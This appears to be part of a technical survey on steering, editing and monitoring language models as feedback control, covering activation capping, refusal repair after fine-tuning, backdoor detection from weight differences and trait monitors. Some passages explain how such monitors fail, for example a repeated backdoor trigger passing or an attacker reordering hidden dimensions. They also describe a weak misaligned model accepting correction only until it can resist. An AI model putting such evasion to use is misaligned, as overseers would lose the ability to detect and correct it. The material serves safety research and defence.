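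These are weak text monitors. A full language model can outperform most probes on difficult attacks, as the previous section's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show, but it costs much more to run. An operator who updates a model often could run such a text monitor alongside the probe. If the probe's flag rate jumps on the day of an update while the text monitor's rate on incoming requests stays level, the probe probably no longer fits the updated model. If both rates jump, the requests have probably changed.

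## Correcting activations during generation

An operator who reads a model's activations can also change them before the model chooses its next token. Researchers often call these methods feedback control. Whether the term is accurate matters in practice, because only feedback adjusts to prompts and conversations nobody anticipated.

A correction is feedback for a quantity if it measures that quantity while the model runs and changes with the quantity's distance from its setpoint. Naming the quantity matters because a method can hold an activation's component along some direction (its *projection*) steady without measuring whether the answer is toxic or dishonest.

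### PID steering

Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which add a derivative term to the proportional and integral terms described earlier. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to steering, treating the model's layers as time steps.

At each layer $k$ they average the activations for prompts with the desired behaviour, do the same for prompts with the unwanted behaviour, and subtract. The difference $r(k)$ is their error signal. Common steering methods add a fixed multiple of $r(k)$, so Nguyen and colleagues classify them as proportional controllers. PID steering instead uses the vector

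$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i\,S(k) + K_d\,\Delta(k)$$

where $S(k)$ is the sum of the errors in all earlier layers and $\Delta(k)$ is the change in the error since the previous layer.

Suppose the errors along one direction are 4, 3 and 2.5 in the first three layers, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The third layer's correction is then 2.5 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.05 × 0.5, or about 3.2.

Their main theoretical result is that proportional steering leaves a steady-state error. They describe the average error by

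$$\bar e(k+1) = \bar A(k)\,\bar e(k) - \bar A(k)\,u(k) + w(k)$$

where $\bar A$ describes how a layer transforms a small difference and $w$ is a disturbance that collects everything this linear description omits. In one dimension, with constant $A$ and $w$ and with $u = K_p e$, the error settles at $w/(1 - A(1-K_p))$. For $A$ = 0.9, $w$ = 1 and $K_p$ = 0.5, that is about 1.8. Integral action removes the part of this error that steering can reach, while any part of $w$ outside the directions that the layer can produce remains.

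Nguyen and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B. With proportional steering alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought the error close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

They also measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw offensive continuations. PID steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama3-8B. The best earlier method, which lacks the integral and derivative terms, reached 0.68% and 1.21%. PID steering's improvement over that method is about as large as the reported variation between runs. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

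### Whether PID steering is feedback

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that PID steering computes its control signals offline and so effectively runs open-loop.

The definition of the error supports them, because $r(k)$ is an average over training prompts, which makes $u(k)$ the same for every user. If a live prompt leaves the activations twice as far from the target as the training prompts did, the added vector doesn't change. Because the vector is constant, a developer could write it into the layers' biases.

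PID steering uses feedback while the developer builds the steering vectors. In the sequential version, Nguyen and colleagues apply the corrections for earlier layers before measuring the error at layer $k$, so each new correction takes account of the previous ones. This feedback ends when the vectors are finished, just as tuning a weight edit on a test set ends at release. The steady-state result therefore applies to the average error on the training prompts, and the error on a new prompt may not disappear.

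The objection does not fully apply to *directional ablation*, which Nguyen and colleagues include in their framework. This method removes an activation's whole component along a direction, like the weakening edit at full strength. The direction is the same for every prompt, but the amount removed depends on the live activation, so the method applies feedback to the projection onto that direction, with a setpoint of zero.

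### A-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues propose a method that measures the live activation at every layer. Let $z_k$ be the activation of the latest token at layer $k$, $v_k$ a unit vector for the behaviour and $\beta_k^{*}$ the target projection. The method adds

$$u_k = (\beta_k^{*} - v_k\cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

to the layer's output. The target is a chosen strength $\lambda$ times the distance between the layer's average activations for wanted and unwanted text. Suppose the target is 5 and $K_k$ simply multiplies $v_k$ by 0.8. A projection of 2 leads to a correction of 2.4, a projection of 5 to none, and a projection of 7 to a correction of −1.6.

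The matrix $K_k$ comes from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control method from 1960. It minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared corrections over all layers, so it takes into account what each correction will do further up the network. For this it needs a linear description of each layer. If $\phi_k$ is the layer's function, then for a small change $\delta$

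$$\phi_k(z+\delta) \approx \phi_k(z) + A_k\delta$$

where $A_k$, the *Jacobian*, contains the layer's partial derivatives at $z$. Computing $A_k$ afresh for every token would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute it once, at an average activation, and reuse the resulting $K_k$.

This shortcut works only if the Jacobians at other activations are similar. The researchers compared 50 of them per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored the alignment of their dominant directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in between. Even for prompts on a single subject, it was only about 0.5 in the middle layers, so the linear description is least reliable there.

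Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on the tracking error. In a simplified form, suppose the controlled layers shrink any deviation to at most a fraction $c$ of its size, and each layer adds a new error of at most $\eta$ because the linear description is inexact. Then

$$|\delta_k| \le c^{\,k-1}|\delta_1| + \eta\,\frac{1-c^{\,k-1}}{1-c}$$

With $c$ = 0.5, $\eta$ = 0.1 and an initial deviation of 1, the bound falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, approaching 0.2 rather than zero. A-LQR has no integral term, so it is itself a proportional controller and may leave a lasting error. The full bound also requires a limit on each layer's curvature, which the researchers estimated from samples. Ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B stayed within the resulting bound at every layer. The bound applies to the projection, not directly to toxicity.

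The paper compares methods by the share of toxic continuations on 1,000 prompts, repeated five times. "Live PID" is the paper's own variant, which applies PID control to the same live error that A-LQR uses.

| Model | Unsteered | Offline PID | Live PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
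| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% | – | 0.28% | 0.22% |

Comparing the two PID columns is the closest test of whether live measurement helps. The live and offline versions showed no clear difference in the first two models and a large one in Qwen-2.5-14B, where offline PID steering failed completely. But the live version also uses a different target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live measurement.

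A-LQR has the lowest toxicity in every row, but it makes the text somewhat less fluent. For Gemma-2-2B, perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text) rose from 8.95 to 12.26. Steering towards truthfulness raised Qwen2.5-32B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55.3 to 84.7 but lowered its MMLU score from 82.8% to 75.4%. Offline PID steering has identical truthfulness scores and error margins for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, probably because of a copying error.

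Skifstad and colleagues list the memory needed to store the matrices $K_k$ as a limitation. For a single behaviour, however, the formula uses only the product $K_kv_k$, so one vector per layer could be stored instead.

### Feedback from one token to the next

A-LQR starts afresh with each token, so it doesn't track whether earlier tokens were off target. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) add this tracking in *Right Token, Right Time*, with a controller called CLABS. CLABS steers a limited share of tokens, always with the same strength, and uses feedback to choose which ones.

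At token $t$ the controller measures the projection $\hat s_t$, in standard deviations from its usual value, and computes the error $e_t = s^{*} - \hat s_t$. It then updates a running average of the error and sets the probability of steering:

$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

with $p_t$ cut off at 0 and 1. Take $p_0$ = 0.2, $\kappa_p$ = 0.1, $\kappa_i$ = 0.2 and $\beta$ = 0.1. If the text has been on target and one token has an error of 1, the probability of steering rises to 0.32. If the error stays at 1 for many tokens, the probability approaches 0.5.

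The running average is a *leaky* integral, in which old errors gradually lose weight. Under a constant error it settles at that error instead of growing, so it acts like extra proportional gain. For a linear model of how steering changes the next token's projection, Eshraghi and colleagues prove that this term reduces the steady-state error without removing it, and they derive gains that keep the loop stable. In tests on two models, CLABS and a simpler gate that steers the least aligned tokens changed behaviour more than the other methods that steered the same share of tokens. CLABS had its largest advantage when it could steer only a few tokens.

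Measuring the result can also show that a correction has had no effect. *Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) steers a music model through a sparse representation that keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a weak correction disappears. Its PID controller measures the target features at every step and increases the correction until they survive. To raise the pitch, the controller needed an average strength of 1.15, while a constant correction used 3.0 for almost the same result (72.7 and 72.3 semitones). It lengthened notes less than constant steering did, and the measure of musical degradation was 8.45 instead of 2.84.

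In both cases the controller still measures something inside the model. With robots, it can use a better measurement, the outcome itself. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the error as, for example, the difference between a desired height and the current one, and adjusts selected neurons in response. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a classifier that scores the text so far, and its scores would sometimes be wrong.

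### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Developers train chatbots to act as a helpful assistant, but a model can drift from this role during a long conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures this drift. They instructed three models to play 275 characters, including a consultant and a ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation across the characters.

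They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. The models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding and writing. They drifted far towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis well, but not how far that reply moved from the previous one. This suggests that drift comes mostly from what users write, and less from a slow build-up inside the conversation.

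Drift along the axis made harmful answers more likely, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's position and its rate of harmful answers to the next question. The correlations are only moderate because the axis doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ the lowest projection allowed, the correction is

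$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose the floor $\tau$ is 4. An activation with a projection of 1.5 gives a minimum of −2.5, so the method adds 2.5 times $v$, which raises the projection to 4. If the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and the method leaves the activation unchanged. The correction is feedback on the projection, because the method measures the projection at every token and corrects any shortfall.

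Lu and colleagues tried several floors and ranges of layers. The best results came from setting the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-playing data and applying it to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They say this percentile is close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. Those replies lie at the high end of the axis, so this makes sense only if Lu and colleagues counted percentiles down from that end. A developer who copies the method should therefore set the floor from the model's own ordinary replies. A floor near their average would also alter many of those replies, perhaps half.

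These settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Scores on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. Without capping, such prompts had produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the responses harmful. Lu and colleagues chose the settings based on results from these same prompts and tests, so the effect might be smaller on new prompts.

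Several conversations that had gone badly were replayed with activation capping. In one of the originals, a simulated user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the original user messages, so they don't show how a person would have reacted to the changed replies.

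Coding may also be less safe than these 15-turn conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding-agent sessions, and many drifted from their usual identity and tone. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset them, but a single reminder largely restored the assistant's tone. A reminder needs no access to activations, so it is worth trying before building a cap.

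### Which corrections fit into the weights

A correction at run time may look like feedback, and a weight edit like its opposite, but the distinction doesn't depend on where the developer puts the correction. Take the linear rule that moves a projection a fraction $a$ of the way towards a setpoint $\tau$:

$$h + a\,d\,(\tau - d\cdot h) = (I - a\,dd^{\top})\,h + a\tau d$$

The right-hand side is a fixed matrix times $h$ plus a fixed vector, which is zero when $\tau$ is zero. In that case, if $h$ is the output of a weight matrix, the rule is the weakening edit from the section on weight edits, and editing the matrix gives the same output as steering at run time. With $a$ = 1, the edited matrix holds its output's projection at zero for every input, as a controller would. If the setpoint $\tau$ is not zero, the developer also has to change the bias.

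A matrix and a bias can't reproduce the clamp, because they always map the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of the two results. With a floor of 4, the clamp takes projections of 1.5 and 6 to 4 and 6. A matrix and a bias that did the same would take the midpoint, 3.75, to 5, but the clamp takes it to 4. A developer could still store the clamp in the model file as an extra layer with a single neuron that computes $\max(0,\ \tau - v\cdot h)$ and adds that multiple of $v$ to $h$.

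| Correction | What it measures while running | Setpoint | Fits a matrix and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID steering with an added vector | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Directional ablation | Projection | 0 | Yes |
| A-LQR | Projection at each layer | $\lambda$ × distance between averages | Yes, with an added linear connection |
| CLABS | Projection at each token and its recent average | $s^{*}$ | No |
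| Activation capping | Projection at each token | At least $\tau$ | No |

The added connection would give the same result as A-LQR only if it acted on the same tokens. A-LQR leaves every prompt token except the last unchanged.

None of the five corrections in the table measures the generated text, so all five are open-loop with respect to behaviour unless something else scores the text and adjusts the setpoint. An ablated direction or a capped projection can stay exactly on target while the model produces toxic text in another way, just as the models in Glass and colleagues' experiments recovered a behaviour while the edit remained in place.

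### What barrier-Lyapunov control guarantees

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, set out to prove that generated text stays at least a minimum distance below a toxicity threshold. Let $h_0$ be a classifier's toxicity score for the last token's activation, $\gamma$ the threshold and $h = \gamma - h_0$ the distance below it. Their controller makes the smallest change to the first token's activation that satisfies a safety condition. This change affects the last token's activation through attention.

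The condition uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that becomes infinite at the edge of the permitted region. One version is

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the minimum clearance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101. The controller keeps the penalty from growing without limit, so the clearance can't fall to $\varepsilon$. With a chosen comfortable clearance $h_c$, the theorem states that

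$$h(t) \ge \min\{h(0),\,h_c\} > \varepsilon$$

In the simulation, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $h_c$ is 0.3. If the toxicity score starts at 0.3, which is a clearance of 0.2, the controller keeps it from rising above 0.3 and pushes it down towards 0.2.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. The classifier's score must be twice differentiable and must not be flat at the current activation. The first token must be able to move the last token's activation in every direction, which must be verified for each model. The proof also assumes that the correction can be as large as necessary and that the controller updates it continuously. Generation must begin with enough clearance, and the clearance must not be shrinking too fast. The guarantee lasts only while the activations stay in the region where these conditions hold. A further result allows for disturbances of limited size that enter through the first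 token.

The theorem treats the layers as continuous time and omits the random sampling of tokens, so Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models. Their simulation has two tokens, each a point on a circle. No trial crossed the toxicity threshold, but 2 of 150 fell below the minimum clearance that the theorem guarantees, probably because the simulated controller updated in steps. The controller kept a median clearance of 0.34 at its closest approach, compared with 0.08 for an earlier method, but used about 56 times as much control effort. With an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1, the controller crossed the threshold in 18% of trials, and the earlier method did so in 55%. Even in a real model, the theorem would only limit the classifier's score, so it would not rule out toxic text that the classifier scores as harmless.

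### Whether directions and caps survive fine-tuning

All these methods rely on directions measured in one version of a model, and fine-tuning can make those directions inaccurate, just as it can for a probe. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, show how large this effect can be. They used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer to improve mathematical reasoning, then moved the vectors between related models. In the table, 1 is the improvement a model gets from its own vectors, and 0 is no improvement.

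| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| From maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| From instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| From maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

For a safeguard, the losses in transfer matter more than the finding Sinii and colleagues emphasise, that most transfers helped. The average over the 14 transfers is only 0.37, and one made the model worse than it was without steering. The closest case to an ordinary update is the transfer from a base model to its instruct version, where vectors kept 55% to 94% of their effect. Some of what transferred may be simple, since in a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting the answer with the word "To" produced about three quarters of the improvement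 from a vector in the last layer. A direction for refusals or for the Assistant's character could transfer better or worse than these vectors.

Mild training may barely move a direction. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions for everyday concepts through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and the ones it plots for one late layer turned by about 11° to 15°. Lu and colleagues also found that the main directions of character are nearly the same in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B.

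A model update can make a cap fail even if its direction is still accurate, because the floor is fixed while the projections can shift. Suppose the floor is 4 and an update adds 3 to every projection. A drifted activation's projection rises from 1.5 to 4.5, so the clamp no longer corrects it. If the update subtracts 3 instead, a normal activation's projection falls from 6 to 3, and the clamp alters it. Lu and colleagues calibrated the cap separately for each model and did not test an old floor on an updated model.

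Harmful fine-tuning may also change behaviour without moving the activations along the capped direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a comparison of two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. LoRA training moved the model's activations along a direction associated with a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A cap on that direction could counter the change from LoRA but would miss the change from full fine-tuning. After an update, the operator therefore has to remeasure the directions and the floor, and test the model's answers with the correction on.

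## Combining edits and monitors and rechecking after each update

An operator who fine-tunes a model every month has to recheck the model's edits, probes and caps each time. These checks can form a second, slower feedback loop that acts between versions of the model, whereas the controllers in the previous section act between layers or tokens. After each update, the operator measures the new model, compares the results with the specification, and releases the model, repairs it or keeps the old version running. In control terms, the training process is the plant and the test set is the sensor. A weight edit runs open-loop after release, but in this loop it serves as an actuator.

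### Measuring and repairing an updated model

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe a software library for running this loop. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five fields and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases, but the type of training data did not predict the size of the drop. Training on code lowered the rate by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, so an operator has to measure the refusal rate of every version.

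The table shows average refusal rates after three kinds of repair. The safety vector is the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its base, and is related to the weight arithmetic described earlier.

| Repair | What the operator needs | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, law | Llama-3.2-3B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 80.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | – | 77.5% | 51.9% | 13.6% |
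| Add a safety vector | Two reference models, a few seconds | 96.7% | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with a safety constraint | The training data, several hours | 93.7% | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| Train against harmful answers | Examples to forget and to keep | 93.7% | 82.8% | 99.1% |

All seven benchmarks count a refusal as correct, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The operator therefore also needs to test how the model responds to harmless requests and whether it has kept its abilities. Another repair that Seth and colleagues tried, for example, reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero.

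The tests also have to cover the task the model is used for. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals of generally harmful requests fell by only four points, to 87.5%. But on a fair-lending test, the share of responses that gave a biased justification, such as an applicant's sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A weight repair followed by gentle steering brought general refusals to 97.5%, above their original level, but left biased justifications at 83.3%, a problem the general test alone would have missed.

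A repair can also be a weight edit like the one for brevity. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction $r$ from the model as it was before fine-tuning and strengthen it in the fine-tuned model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W$$

This edit differs from the earlier strengthening edit only in the matrix $\Pi$, which keeps the part of the output that lies in the directions most common in outputs for harmful prompts. Suppose the refusal direction $r$ is (1, 0) and harmful prompts produce outputs along (0.6, 0.8). A harmful output of (3, 4) lies entirely along that second direction, so the edit adds 3$\alpha$ to its refusal component. A harmless output of (4, −3) is perpendicular to it, so the edit adds nothing, whereas the earlier edit would add 4$\alpha$.

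The edit made a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on financial data answer far fewer harmful financial requests, 7.0% instead of 71.8%. Wrongful refusals rose by 1.3 points, and the model's score on one reading test fell from 91 to 86. The edit helped much less with a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on finance, and two kinds of attack on that model succeeded exactly as often as before.

The edit amplifies what remains of the refusal signal after fine-tuning but does not repair the damage. Chhabra and colleagues found that almost none of the loss came from the weights of the layer they edited; earlier layers were passing it a weaker signal. A later update that weakens the signal further may therefore require another edit. In their tests on one medical model, an automated attack succeeded 31% of the time without an edit, 25% with an edit based on the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, and 4%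 with one based on the original model's. Glass and colleagues advise recomputing directions after each update, but since the original direction worked better here, an operator should also keep the old one and test both.

The recheck should have a tolerance, and the operator should not repair a model that falls within it. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that further safety training with LoRA and two other methods sometimes made models less safe, possibly because their safeguards were already robust.

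### Reading the weight changes

Behavioural tests can miss a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a secret phrase is in the prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for such behaviours in the weights themselves, without needing the training data. They subtract the old weights from the new and split the difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

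Each part turns an input along $v_i$ into an output along $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The first few $u_i$ are therefore the directions in which training changed the layer's output most. The method takes 20 from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. It then runs ordinary conversations through the new model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. The monitor flags a prompt if any of its similarities falls outside the range for that direction.

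False alarms become rarer as the operator adds conversations. The $n$-th ordinary conversation has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low, so with $t$ directions the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. With 1,280 directions, the operator would need 256,000 conversations to guarantee a rate of at most 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested 13 backdoored models. In ten of them, the monitor flagged at least 99% of the model's responses to harmful prompts that contained the trigger. In the other three, it flagged 44% to 75%. The false-positive rate on ordinary conversations never exceeded 1.2%. They attribute one of the three weaker results to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the monitor's ranges. Gradual drift could escape the monitor for the same reason. If an update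 makes the model slightly less likely to refuse any user, the change will also appear in ordinary conversations, so the ranges will include it.

In monitoring mode, the algorithm widens a range to include each prompt it flags, so a second use of the same trigger may pass. An operator should freeze the ranges after calibration. An attacker who knows the method could reorder the model's hidden dimensions so that subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a meaningless result, though the difference would then be suspiciously large.

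### Tracking traits during fine-tuning

*Persona vectors*, the activation directions that weight steering outperformed in an earlier section, can show a trait shifting while training is still under way. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven such directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations $\bar h$ at one layer, and compute the movement along each direction $d_j$ since the start:

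$$\Delta s_j = (\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot d_j$$

A statistical model fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs of the same language model predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. On 468 checkpoints from runs with unfamiliar training data, it missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. A monitor that used only an "evil" persona vector missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

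The seven-trait monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four set off the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The monitor mainly saves money, because the operator needs to run the full behavioural test only after an alarm.

The monitor also needs recalibration when the training changes. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before Nghiem and colleagues refitted it and 16% afterwards. They could not make it reliable when training started from a model that was already misaligned. In a monthly loop, each version may start from the last, so an undetected problem in one month can make the monitor unreliable in the next. Changing the base model also requires new vectors, since *Tracing Persona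 Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that they keep changing during pretraining before they settle.

### Preventative steering

Persona vectors can also prevent some of the shift. In *preventative steering*, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, $\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$, and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires a component of 5 along $v$, and the model's own component is 1. Ordinary training would raise it to 5. If the developer adds 6 during training, the total is 7, so training lowers the model's own component to −1 to bring the total down to 5. The component stays at −1 when the developer removes the vector.

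*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. At the start of training on "evil" answers, the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which training pushed the activations was 0.012 without the vector added and −0.021 with it. Removing the component of the training signal along the evil vector weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of the protection.

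After training on strongly evil answers, the unprotected model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, and the protected one scored 33.3. With milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. The protection also partly blocked harmless learning. When every training answer was in capital letters, the unprotected model wrote 99% of its text in capitals and the protected one 51%. Stronger steering lowered the evil score to 2.8 but also blocked the model from learning to write in capitals. The method hardly worked for some traits. For example, the score for making things up fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

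Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the vector with a temporary weight edit. They train an adapter to show the unwanted trait, attach it during fine-tuning and then discard it. Across nine experiments, this on average suppressed unwanted traits more than preventative steering did, but preserved less of the wanted learning. A version that learns when to apply the adapter preserved about as much of the wanted learning as preventative steering and still suppressed unwanted traits more, though the margins of error were wide.

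A simpler precaution is to penalise the model during training for moving its output probabilities away from the original's. In *Objective Matters* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no persona drift after training on school mathematics with such a penalty, but most of the drift without the penalty was also within the margin of error. In Riché and colleagues' experiments, where the training data openly showed the unwanted trait, a similar penalty was the weakest of the established methods.

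### Millidge's argument for feedback

This kind of loop could matter far more if AI systems come to train their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, by Beren Millidge, argues that no initial alignment could be precise enough to last through many such rounds, but that it doesn't have to be if errors are corrected along the way. Millidge compares this to sending a rocket to Mars. Turbulence would push even a perfectly aimed rocket millions of kilometres off course, so real spacecraft correct their course during the flight. In Millidge's view, pessimists overlook this kind of correction when they assume that the first system's values must be exactly right.

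Feedback can work despite errors in the starting point and without a detailed model of the system. Near a stable operating point, even a crude controller often works, as long as each correction moves the system in the intended direction. Developers would still need a target, tests that cover most of the ways the model could go wrong, and a reliable way to correct it, such as retraining. Delay should be less of a problem than in a spacecraft, because developers can wait for the tests to finish after each round.

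One commenter objected that the setpoint is vague and that nobody can reliably measure a model's distance from it. With a good measure, the commenter argued, developers could adjust the weights and would not need control theory. Adjusting weights until a measurement improves is itself feedback, so the doubt about measurement is the more serious objection. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, then tested whether it would seek more resources or autonomy than a task required. With reasoning on, it gave the right answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than a model trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points.

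Another commenter warned that changes may be abrupt, which would make trends from earlier rounds misleading. Kaplan's results contain a small example. As the harmful share of the training data rose, the model's internal readings moved steadily, but its answers with reasoning on hardly changed until the share reached 90%, when the gap jumped to 8.7 points. An operator extrapolating from the earlier answers would not have predicted that jump.

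A third objection is that the first systems may already have the wrong goals and accept correction only because they are too weak to resist. Feedback would then seem to work and suddenly fail. Millidge's plan assumes an initial model aligned well enough to help with its own correction, or at least not to obstruct it, so the objection still stands. For today's monthly fine-tuning, where people run every step, the faulty sensor is the more pressing problem.

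### Combining a preset correction with feedback

A preset edit leaves a smaller error for feedback to correct. In the earlier example, an update lengthens answers from 80 tokens to 120. If previous updates had the same effect, the operator can ship the next one with an edit meant to remove the extra 40 tokens. If the edit removes only 30, answers are still 10 tokens too long. Proportional feedback with a gain of 3 would also leave them 10 tokens too long on its own. Using both reduces the excess to 10/(1 + 3), or 2.5 tokens.

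A weight edit and a monitor can likewise back each other up, as long as they fail on different inputs. In an earlier example, a monitor that blocked 95% of harmful answers reduced their rate from 1% to 0.05%. If that 1% is made up of answers that got past an edit, and the same features that got them past it also hide half of them from the monitor, the rate falls only to 0.5%.

An edit and a monitor overlap completely when they rely on the same direction $d$ at the same place. A full-strength weakening edit keeps the output's component along $d$ at zero for every input, so a probe that reads $d$ there will give every prompt the same score, whatever the model then writes.

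In Grant and colleagues' results, ordinary training on evil answers raised the model's reading on the evil vector by 5.7, as it should. After preventative steering with that vector, the reading was 7.0 below the original model's, but the answers still scored 33.3 for evil. A monitor using the same vector would have shown an improvement. The operator therefore needs at least one check that does not use the vector used in the edit, such as a classifier that reads the finished text, and should measure how many of the edit's failures that check catches.

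### A monthly schedule

For example, a company might host a reasoning model and fine-tune it each month on new support conversations. The model has a brevity edit with a target of 80 tokens, and a probe screens for harmful requests. The numbers here are illustrative.

| When | Check | Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 training steps | Trait readings | Predicted misalignment above 6% | Pause and run the behavioural test | Training engineer |
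| After training | Refusals on 400 harmful requests, with reasoning on and off | Below 94% in either setting | Train briefly on safety examples, or edit the refusal direction | Safety lead |
| Next | Mean length on 300 prompts | Outside 70–90 tokens | Retune the brevity edit | Training engineer |
| On the final weights | Probe's flags on 1,000 stored harmless prompts | Fewer than 4 or more than 16 | Reset the threshold | Monitoring engineer |
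| On the final weights | Share of labelled harmful prompts caught | Below 70% | Train a new probe | Monitoring engineer |
| First two days, on 5% of traffic | Flag rates of the probe and a text monitor | Probe's rate doubles and the text monitor's does not | Return to last month's model | Engineer on call |
| Weekly | Human review of 500 released answers | More than two harmful | Tighten the threshold and investigate | Safety lead |

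The triggers allow for random variation in test results. If the true refusal rate is 97%, fewer than one in a thousand tests of 400 requests will measure a rate below 94%.

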